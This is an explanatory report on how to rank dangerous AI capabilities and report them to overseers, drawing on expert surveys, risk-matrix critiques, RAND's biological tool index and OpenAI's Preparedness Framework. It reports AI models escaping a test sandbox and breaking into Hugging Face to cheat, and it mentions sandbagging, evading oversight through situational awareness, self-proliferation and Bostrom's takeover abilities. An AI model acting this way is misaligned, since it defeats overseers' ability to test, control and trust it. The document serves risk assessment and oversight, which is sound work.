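# Ranking the dangerous capabilities of AI systems and reporting them to overseers

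## What a ranking of dangerous capabilities has to measure

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, when someone makes it try, that could contribute to serious harm. Examples include finding unknown flaws in widely used software, coaching a person through the laboratory work of growing a virus, and persuading a stranger to hand over money. General-purpose systems have many such capabilities to some degree. Developers often discover them only after training, because training for general skill produces harmful skills along with useful ones.

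An AI system's overseers are the people with authority over it, including the developer's safety staff, executives, and board, as well as outside evaluators and regulators. They have to decide what to do about its dangerous capabilities, and their main difficulty is setting priorities. Testing time and security staff are scarce, so an overseer who receives a list of twenty worrying abilities has to pick the few to guard against first.

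"Threat value" is a convenient phrase for the harm a capability could add to the world, given who could use it and what defences exist, but there is no agreed unit for it and no standard way to measure it.

### What goes into the order

A ranking should start with severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, defines a risk as "extreme" if the harm would reach tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states. The ranking also has to measure likelihood separately. Likelihood depends partly on who gains the ability, since many more people could misuse a skill if it spread from a few hundred specialists to anyone with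 an internet connection. It also depends on how much the system adds to the tools those people already have, and on how well existing defences would hold.

A ranking also has to measure whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI's five criteria for screening capabilities cover several of these considerations.

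Part of this fits into a rough formula. For each kind of actor:

added expected harm = (number who would try) × (rise in their chance of success) × (harm per success)

A small change in one estimated probability can reverse the ranking, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one capability raises the success rate of 1,000 fraudsters from 10% to 30%, and each success does $1 million of harm. The 200 additional frauds do $200 million of harm. Suppose another capability helps five groups that want to start an epidemic, raising each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and each success does $100 billion of harm. The added expected harm is 5 × 0.002 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the epidemic capability ranks first. If it raised each group's chance to only 1.2 in 1,000, the added expected harm would be $100 million, and the fraud capability would rank first.

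No experiment could distinguish between those two probabilities for an event that has never happened, so the order would depend on somebody's judgement, however precise the arithmetic looks. The formula also treats a recoverable loss and a permanent one as equal if the dollar amounts match, which is a reason to give irreversible harms extra weight. How much extra weight depends on values and can't be determined by better tests.

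### The basic terms

A capability is something a system can do when made to try, even if it normally doesn't. A dog with strong jaws can break a person's skin, even if it never has. Propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability unprompted or against instructions; for the dog, it is how often it bites visitors. Shevlane and colleagues divide testing the same way, with one set of evaluations for what a model can do and another for whether it would use those abilities to cause harm. When a human criminal directs the system, the criminal supplies the intent, so the system's capability matters most. A system acting on its own needs both the capability and the propensity to cause harm.

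A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm, including who acts and what they need. For example, a shopkeeper might trace a burglary from the unlocked back door to the van waiting in the alley. She can then see that a cheap bolt on the door would stop the burglary, which she would not learn from just knowing that burglars exist.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI system than with the other tools available. It depends on what the person already knows, just as satellite navigation greatly helps a tourist find a back street but hardly helps an experienced taxi driver. Uplift differs from performance because it is measured against other tools. A model that recites dangerous facts found on the first page of a web search may score well on a knowledge test and still provide almost no uplift.

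Elicitation means trying to get a system to perform as well as it can in a test. Someone measuring a car's top speed would use an empty track, good tyres and a skilled driver. For AI systems, the equivalents are better prompts, access to tools, more computing time per question, and further training. The effect can be large. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for preventing severe harm, cites a case in which techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times.

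A capability threshold is a specified level of ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt once it is reached. In the European Union, for example, a vehicle that can exceed 45 km/h doesn't count as a moped, so its rider needs a fuller licence even if they never ride that fast. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm that people will accept, whatever capability causes it. Similarly, a town that will tolerate one serious flood a century builds its embankment to that standard, whether the water comes from rain or melting snow.

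AI companies mostly work with capability thresholds. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), they have begun to specify levels of ability that trigger extra scrutiny and safeguards. Shah and colleagues set such a threshold where access to the model would significantly increase an actor's power to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Thresholds are practical because staff can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe. But a threshold should be based on a view of how much risk is tolerable, and the two are often not connected.

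*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, gives OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to that definition. Without that link, an overseer can't tell whether two capabilities that have each reached their threshold are equally dangerous.

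### Distance to harm

How dangerous an AI capability is depends heavily on who uses it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, Carter Musheno describes an actor climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a specific harm becomes feasible for that actor, and the rungs are the expertise, money, materials and access needed to reach it. Almost all actors start partway up because they already have some of these. An AI system adds some of the missing rungs, and the remaining obstacle depends on how many the actor still lacks.

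The danger of an AI system that can explain uranium enrichment and help plan it depends on who uses it. A novice learns a good deal from the system but is still very far from a bomb, because he has no centrifuges, fissile material or factory. A trained nuclear engineer working alone learns less and lacks the same equipment. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has the scientists and much of the equipment, so advice on arranging centrifuges or buying parts might supply one of the last things it needs. Musheno draws here on work by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower knowledge barriers for states in this position. An overseer would rank the ability low for the novice and the lone engineer, and much higher for the state.

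Biology offers a case where experts using AI are a greater concern than novices. In research that Musheno dates to August 2026, scientists used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. The project needed specially tuned models, DNA synthesis, extensive laboratory screening and experts to carry it out. A novice could do little with the same models, but a well-equipped laboratory, or a technically able insider with bad intentions, could do more.

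Cyberattacks are closer to the opposite pattern. The whole operation takes place online, so a novice faces fewer physical obstacles, while a state with its own skilled hackers gains mainly speed and scale. A list that ranks "hacking" above "biology" without specifying the actor therefore omits much of what an overseer needs to know.

One limit of this picture, which Musheno points out himself, is that the height of a gate shows how hard a harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be, so severity has to be assessed separately. The rungs are also less interchangeable than a ladder suggests, since advice can't replace a missing centrifuge. The distances in his charts are his own analysis, so they are more useful for finding the right questions than for settling a ranking. But his questions are good. He wants evaluators to record the actor, the harm, which bottleneck the model weakens, what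 human effort and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. Finding software flaws clearly helps defenders too, which makes it awkward to place on a list of dangers at all.

Sometimes the AI system itself is the actor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. According to Musheno, they climbed much of the ladder by themselves. A ranking based only on what the system could do for a criminal would miss this case, so it has to measure propensity as well as capability.

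### Earlier lists and their principles

Lists of worrying abilities are older than the systems that now have them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an influential one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, gives his six "superpowers" along with their uses:

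- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

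Bostrom chose his six superpowers for their usefulness in seizing control and did not rank them. Each counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant thought intelligence amplification much more important than the others. Another agreed that it seemed the most important but doubted that it was the only route, because an AI with extreme social skill could get human researchers to improve it, and one that could hack could steal the money to hire them. This is an obstacle to any ranking. If an AI can use one ability to gain another, the first ability's rank depends on what it can be used to gain as well as on the harm it does directly.

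Shevlane and colleagues wrote their list nine years later, with real models to test. Its nine entries are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (the system's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test), and self-proliferation (its ability to copy itself and keep itself running). They call the list non-exhaustive and don't rank its entries. They use a severity threshold to decide which risks are in scope. Most of the nine are on the list because they help someone exert influence or threaten security, but situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight.

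They also expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, though a user or hired workers can sometimes supply a missing one. Their rule of thumb is therefore to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities together would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This makes ranking capabilities one by one look doubtful. A severity ranking would put situational awareness near the bottom because it does no harm by itself, yet it can make the tests for every capability ranked above it unreliable.

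A later forum post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposes focusing first on "strategically superhuman" agents, which are AI agents better than the best groups of humans at acting strategically in the real world. The relevant skills are predicting, persuading and organising people and institutions, and planning and gathering resources over years. The post argues that other weaknesses hardly matter, because such an agent can pay people to do what it can't, such as solving a Rubik's cube.

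The author concedes that the milestone is vague. One commenter objected that if people use AI tools to strengthen their own strategy, the bar for "superhuman" rises with them and AI might never cross it. The author was content for the bar to move, but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of the human improvements. The principle also concerns only humanity losing control to AI agents, so a system that could help a terrorist make a pathogen but had no strategic sense would rank well below where most overseers would want it.

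AI companies have moved towards assessing specific harms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research among the threat models common to major developers. Two of Bostrom's six capabilities, hacking and intelligence amplification, are still recognisable in this list.

### What tests cannot rule out

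All of these orderings depend on knowing what a system can do. Tests can show that a system has a harmful capability, but as of mid-2026 they cannot rule one out, because other testers, or the same testers with more effort, might find what was missed. The worst behaviour observed in testing is therefore a lower bound on the worst the system could produce.

Evaluations can miss capabilities that a system already has. Shevlane and colleagues recount that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Shah and colleagues suggest that evaluators try as hard to draw out a system's capabilities as a motivated bad actor would, but they regard the right amount of effort as an open question. Evaluators also cannot ethically let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, so they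 use substitutes such as an exam on the steps involved. A system may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A system may have a dangerous capability that testers failed to trigger. If an overseer puts every untriggered capability at the bottom of the list, the ranking partly measures the testers' skill. It seems wiser to record how hard the testers tried, and to keep a severe capability high on the list while there is little evidence that the system lacks it.

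### Ordering, understanding and acting

Overseers must rank the capabilities, check that the people who rely on the ranking have understood it, and act on it. Success at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the others.

The considerations above mostly help rank dangerous capabilities. Experts can rank them by vote, a company can use written criteria, and analysts can study which step of an attack AI makes easier.

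Checking whether overseers understand the results is easier to overlook. Shevlane and colleagues recommend demonstrations for policymakers, the public and company leaders, through videos or interactive sessions, and want some evaluations to be clear to people with little technical knowledge. This should help, but a board member can watch a striking demonstration and still not know whether a novice could repeat it at home. A firmer check would be to have her predict the result of a trial before seeing it, then compare the two.

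Acting means deciding whether to train, release, restrict or hold back a system. Shevlane and colleagues argue that sufficiently worrying results should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define capability thresholds, and what happens when a model reaches one. Evidence that such risk management works in practice remains limited. A company can therefore rank a danger correctly and explain it well to its board, but still have little basis for knowing whether its safeguards are enough.

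## A panel of 272 experts ranks AI risks by severity

When there are too few past disasters to count, one way to rank risks is to ask many specialists and combine their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The core team works mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. The panel put "dangerous capabilities" at or near the top of a list of 24 risks. But it rated all such capabilities together, so an overseer can't tell from the study which one to guard against first.

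### How the panel reached its ratings

In the Delphi method, experts answer alone and anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can revise their answers before the next round. This avoids a meeting, where the most senior or confident person tends to sway the others. Repeated rounds should reduce differences that come from misreading a definition without removing real disagreement.

The study had three rounds, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and could add written reasons. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers, one another's comments, and summaries of them drafted by a language model. Some experts changed their minds. One raised a rating of how vulnerable education is from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the other comments. Another, who had published on the welfare of AI systems, explained why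 they were keeping their rating.

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Universities employed 102 of them and frontier AI companies only nine. Each expert rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 120 for dangerous capabilities. The raters therefore had some knowledge of each risk, but different groups rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues concede that someone who has chosen to specialise in a danger may well be more worried about it than most.

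The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Most are problems such as discrimination, loss of privacy, scams, unemployment and governance failure, rather than capabilities. The risk called "competitive dynamics" is a race between developers or states that pushes them to release unsafe systems.

### The five levels of severity

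For each risk, an expert had 100 percentage points to spread over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The levels had descriptions for ten kinds of harm. These are the two that are easiest to count:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
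| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

The other eight kinds include damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. At level 5, damage to democratic norms means global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

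Saeri and colleagues first set the bottom of severity level 5 at $10 billion in losses, but they raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They left level 4 unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels. They considered adding a sixth level to fill the gap but decided that it would tire the experts for little gain in precision.

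The experts did all this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The team deliberately kept the second description vague because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer the answers. So one expert may have imagined a serious licensing regime and another a few voluntary audits.

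### What the panel found

The mean severity in the table below is the average severity level, weighted by the probability the experts gave each level. The chance of catastrophe is the average probability they gave level 5.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
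| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

These estimates are very high. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10% (the other two were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment), but none fell below 5%. Adding the figures up would be a mistake, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

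Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell furthest for risks where it had been high, such as dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, which each dropped by about ten percentage points. Safety work might help most with these risks, but a risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%, and the experts may have been thinking of work already under way. The study can't separate these explanations, and the experts did not rate how well any particular safeguard would work.

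For most risks, the panel gave the main responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and it judged users and the general public the most exposed.

### One group for eight capabilities

Saeri and colleagues distinguish two similar-sounding top risks by whether the harm needs a human attacker. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to write malware, design a bioweapon or run autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities of the system that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment (the system pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) or accident.

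The definition of the second group names eight abilities, all those on the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues except long-horizon planning. The panel gave the whole group one rating, so the 21.5% might mostly reflect fear of cyber-offence, of self-proliferation, or of several abilities in combination, and the published figures don't show which. Splitting the group would have added many questions to a survey that already covered 24 risks under two scenarios, plus the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries. Saeri and colleagues suggest splitting the highest-priority risks in follow-up work.

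The experts also seem to have found it hard to keep the two groups separate in practice. One panellist based a severity rating for dangerous capabilities on AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which they thought had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties. Under the study's own rule, this example belongs under weapons because soldiers use the drones on purpose. The supplementary material lists mutually exclusive categories as a reason for choosing the taxonomy, but the main text accepts that these two overlap and that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. If many experts had the same scenarios in mind for both, the near-identical figures of 21.5% and 21.0% partly count the same judgement twice.

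### How the measure changes the order

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, yet their chances of catastrophe differ by almost five percentage points. This can happen because different spreads of probability can have the same average. For example, one expert might give 20% to catastrophic harm, 30% to severe, 30% to substantial and 20% to minor, while another gives 10%, 45%, 30% and 15%. Both averages are 3.5, although the first expert thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely.

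The top five risks also depend on the measure. Misalignment was not among them by mean severity, but the panel put its chance of catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual, well above the 12.8% for false information. An overseer who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes would replace false information with misalignment in the top five.

A third measure ranks the risks differently again. All 272 experts could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this measure but only twentieth by severity. Perhaps experts overrate risks outside their field when those risks are in the news, or perhaps they care about something the severity scale leaves out.

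Small differences in any of these lists deserve little weight. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics overlap between 16.9% and 21.6%. Overlap doesn't prove that the two averages are equal, but by a rough calculation that treats the two sets of raters as independent, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they call a difference real. The gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is negligible.

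The intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty. They come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average changes. This shows how much the result depends on which experts took part. If the whole field shares a mistaken belief, the interval can be narrow and still miss the truth.

### When a score reverses the ranking

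Mean severity has a more fundamental problem that surveying more experts would not fix. In an invented example, risk A has a 10% chance of killing 1 million people (level 5), and risk B has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 (level 4).

| | Probability × level | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 |
| Risk B | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 |

B is about seven times as bad as A by the first calculation, but A is more than a hundred times as bad as B by the second. Putting the leftover probability at level 1, as the panel's averages would if no harm occurred otherwise, doesn't fix the first calculation. A then scores 1.4 and B scores 3.7, so B still ranks as worse.

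This happens because the level numbers are ordinal, meaning they show the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Level 5 counts as only a quarter worse than level 4 in the arithmetic, although deaths differ by a factor of 1,000 between these two risks. Even within level 4, the death toll can range from about a hundred to a million.

Risk managers have argued about this for years because of the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity whose coloured cells set each risk's priority. The matrix is popular in fields from highway construction to counter-terrorism. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined its mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can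 rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls the second fault risk inversion and describes work on a replacement that uses real quantities throughout.

Cox's harshest finding is that when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than picking at random. In an invented example, a matrix counts a probability as high above 50% and a loss as high above $50 million. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is low on both counts, so it is rated green, although its expected loss is $14 million. A 10% chance of losing $65 million and a 70% chance of losing $5 million are each high on one count, so both are rated yellow, but their expected losses are only $6.5 million and $3.5 million. A manager who follows the matrix would address these two smaller risks first.

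Many AI risks have roughly this shape, from frequent scams to a possible engineered pandemic. The Delphi study avoids part of the problem because its experts gave probabilities as numbers instead of choosing between "likely" and "unlikely", and the chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on the level numbers. The chance of catastrophe is the better column to read, but an event that kills 900,000 people adds nothing to it, and an event that kills everyone counts no more than one that kills just over a million.

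Coarse scales have a fair defence: nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a death toll, so experts asked for one would have to invent a precise figure. Five described levels let people from different fields judge unlike harms in the same terms and quickly see where they disagree. Saeri and colleagues say they needed a common rubric and used the best they could find. Cox advises caution and careful explanation of the judgements built into the ratings, rather than a ban. That seems right to me as a standard for sorting risks into rough groups, but it can't justify placing a risk that scores 3.49 above one that scores 3.47.

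### Scoring particular tools instead

Another approach is to score specific systems. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did so in 2025 with the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. These tools are mostly specialised models that work on biological data, for example to design a protein or predict how a virus will mutate. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also counts components of increasingly automated biological workflows as biological tools.

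*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Sana Zakaria, RAND Europe, 2026) describes how its team chose and scored the tools. The team defined eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It then collected 1,131 tools: 890 from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. It narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs. It scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the two scores into a composite.

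RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern. Several have capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, so at least eight of the 13 can no longer be recalled. The team picked the 57 finalists for being advanced, so the 23% share of Red tools can't be generalized to all biological tools.

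A Red rating applies to a particular tool, so a regulator could ask its developer for tests or safeguards. That makes it easier for an overseer to act on than the panel's figure of 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", which doesn't identify a developer. The score also directly accounts for the tool's availability.

The public can't check the ratings, however. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend-style research event, that the index doesn't name its finalists. They think this is deliberate, since a public list of the most worrying tools would also help someone looking for such a tool. To study the rules on protein engineering, the category with the most items needing immediate action, they had to build a substitute list from another database, and it lacked some influential protein models.

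### The Delphi team's own objections

Saeri and colleagues raise three objections to their own numbers, and these are a useful test for the index as well.

They doubt that the anchors match across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. The ratio of money to casualties also changes between levels. The bottom of level 3 pairs one casualty with a loss of $1 million, while the bottom of level 5 pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. An expert thinking about money could therefore reach "catastrophic" much more easily than one thinking about lives, and the averages mix the two. One panellist also asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI, which matters a great deal for scams because they would exist anyway.

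This objection mostly doesn't apply to the index, because its two scores describe the tool and nobody has to trade deaths against dollars. But the composite doesn't measure the amount of harm either. Cox's criticism of coarse ratings applies here too, since a Red tool could be slightly more dangerous than an Amber one or a thousand times more, and two Red tools could differ just as widely.

Overlapping categories are a problem for both projects. The panel's categories do not clearly separate capabilities from weapons, or distinguish between related risks such as disinformation and loss of trust. For biological tools, Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries as specialised tools, biology foundation models and general-purpose AI converge. A design tool that only a trained biologist can operate might deserve a modest score by itself. If it were connected to a general-purpose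 model that plans the work and runs the tool repeatedly, many more people could use it, and a score for the tool alone would not reflect that change.

The last objection is that the panel's percentages are beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 20% predictions come true about a fifth of the time. Nobody has shown this for the panel, whose members are risk specialists and may overrate extreme outcomes compared with practised forecasters. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and note that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across it. But they also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would count a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which treats the beliefs as measured probabilities. It's still worrying if most specialists in a field hold beliefs like these, but the figure alone isn't enough to justify a legal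 limit.

The index makes claims about what tools can do, which experts can test. It doesn't forecast disasters, so it can't be miscalibrated in the way a forecast can. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper evaluations of the priority tools, along with red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The ratings will become outdated, since most of the finalists had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, and plans to update it continuously, publish summaries, and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

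## OpenAI's criteria for the capabilities it tracks

A developer about to release a model needs a shorter list than an expert panel does, because it has to test for every item and prepare safeguards against it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, lists three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. This is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Version 1, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), came out sixteen months earlier.

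### The five criteria

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it addresses lesser harms through its other safety work.

This definition gives deaths a lot of weight relative to financial losses. If 2,000 deaths and $200 billion in losses both just meet it, one death counts as much as $100 million, whereas the minimum for the Delphi panel's top level implied $100,000 per death. A wave of fraud that cost $50 billion would not meet OpenAI's definition, but an attack that killed 3,000 people would. Political damage counts only if it leads to deaths or financial losses, although the Delphi scale and the definition of extreme risk by Shevlane and colleagues both include it.

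A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in this area ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
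- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A capability must meet all of these criteria to be tracked, so extreme severity can't make up for failing another one. The criteria don't score or rank the capabilities that pass.

Suppose a model could coach someone with basic technical training through making a known pathogen. There is a causal path from the laboratory advice to the release of the pathogen, and an outbreak could kill thousands. OpenAI can test for this ability with evaluations that cover five stages of creating a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how well the model troubleshoots laboratory work. Experts could already make such pathogens in 2021, but an outcome also counts as net new if it is new for a particular kind of actor, in this case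 people with only basic training. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, so the capability meets all five of OpenAI's criteria.

Help with building a nuclear weapon doesn't meet the criteria, although its worst outcome is hardly less severe. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in version 2. It explained that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion nuclear help fails. The secrecy makes the capability hard to measure, and the physical barriers weaken the causal link between a model's help and severe harm. Those barriers matter less for a state with a civilian nuclear industry, but OpenAI would have the same trouble testing how much a model would help such a state.

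The net-new criterion uses 2021 as a fixed baseline, so it counts all the improvement since then. If OpenAI compared each model only with last year's, a series of small improvements could eventually enable a novice to build a weapon without any single model seeming to add much.

### High and Critical thresholds

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. In the table, a "zero-day" is a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. A "hardened" system is a well-protected one.

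| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |
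| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. For example, more people making a known pathogen would amplify an existing danger. A new pathogen, or a laboratory that makes one with no human involved, would be a new danger that existing defences might not be designed for.

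The High biological threshold is about novices, while half of the Critical threshold is about experts. A specialised model that helped trained virologists design something new but was useless to everyone else could in principle reach Critical without reaching High. Showing that a model hasn't reached High therefore doesn't rule out that it has reached Critical.

One of OpenAI's indicators of self-improvement, a fivefold speedup in model development, would be confirmed late. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, like the one from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks. If the company waited three months to confirm that this pace was lasting, it would already have gone through about three generations of models. OpenAI calls the speedup a lagging indicator. The superhuman research agent is the leading indicator, which should give an earlier warning.

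Version 1 also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI removed them because they played no part in how its staff actually did the work.

### What each level requires

When a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must have security controls during development and, before releasing the model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. High capability in self-improvement requires only the security controls. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misaligned actions before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that can break out of its restrictions could undermine OpenAI's ability to track and control every other risk.

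At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. As of April 2025, it had not worked out which safeguards would be enough, so the rule in all three categories is to halt development until it has specified them. This is a sensible default because it requires OpenAI to stop when it does not know how to proceed safely.

But OpenAI also writes the standard for ending the halt. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may give opinions and run tests but have no vote.

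The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 clearly better than version 1, partly because it prominently includes the risk of misaligned models inside the company. It still calls the new version inadequate. One reason is that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean a one in a hundred chance of disaster or one in a million, so two people could apply it to the same test results and reach opposite decisions about a release.

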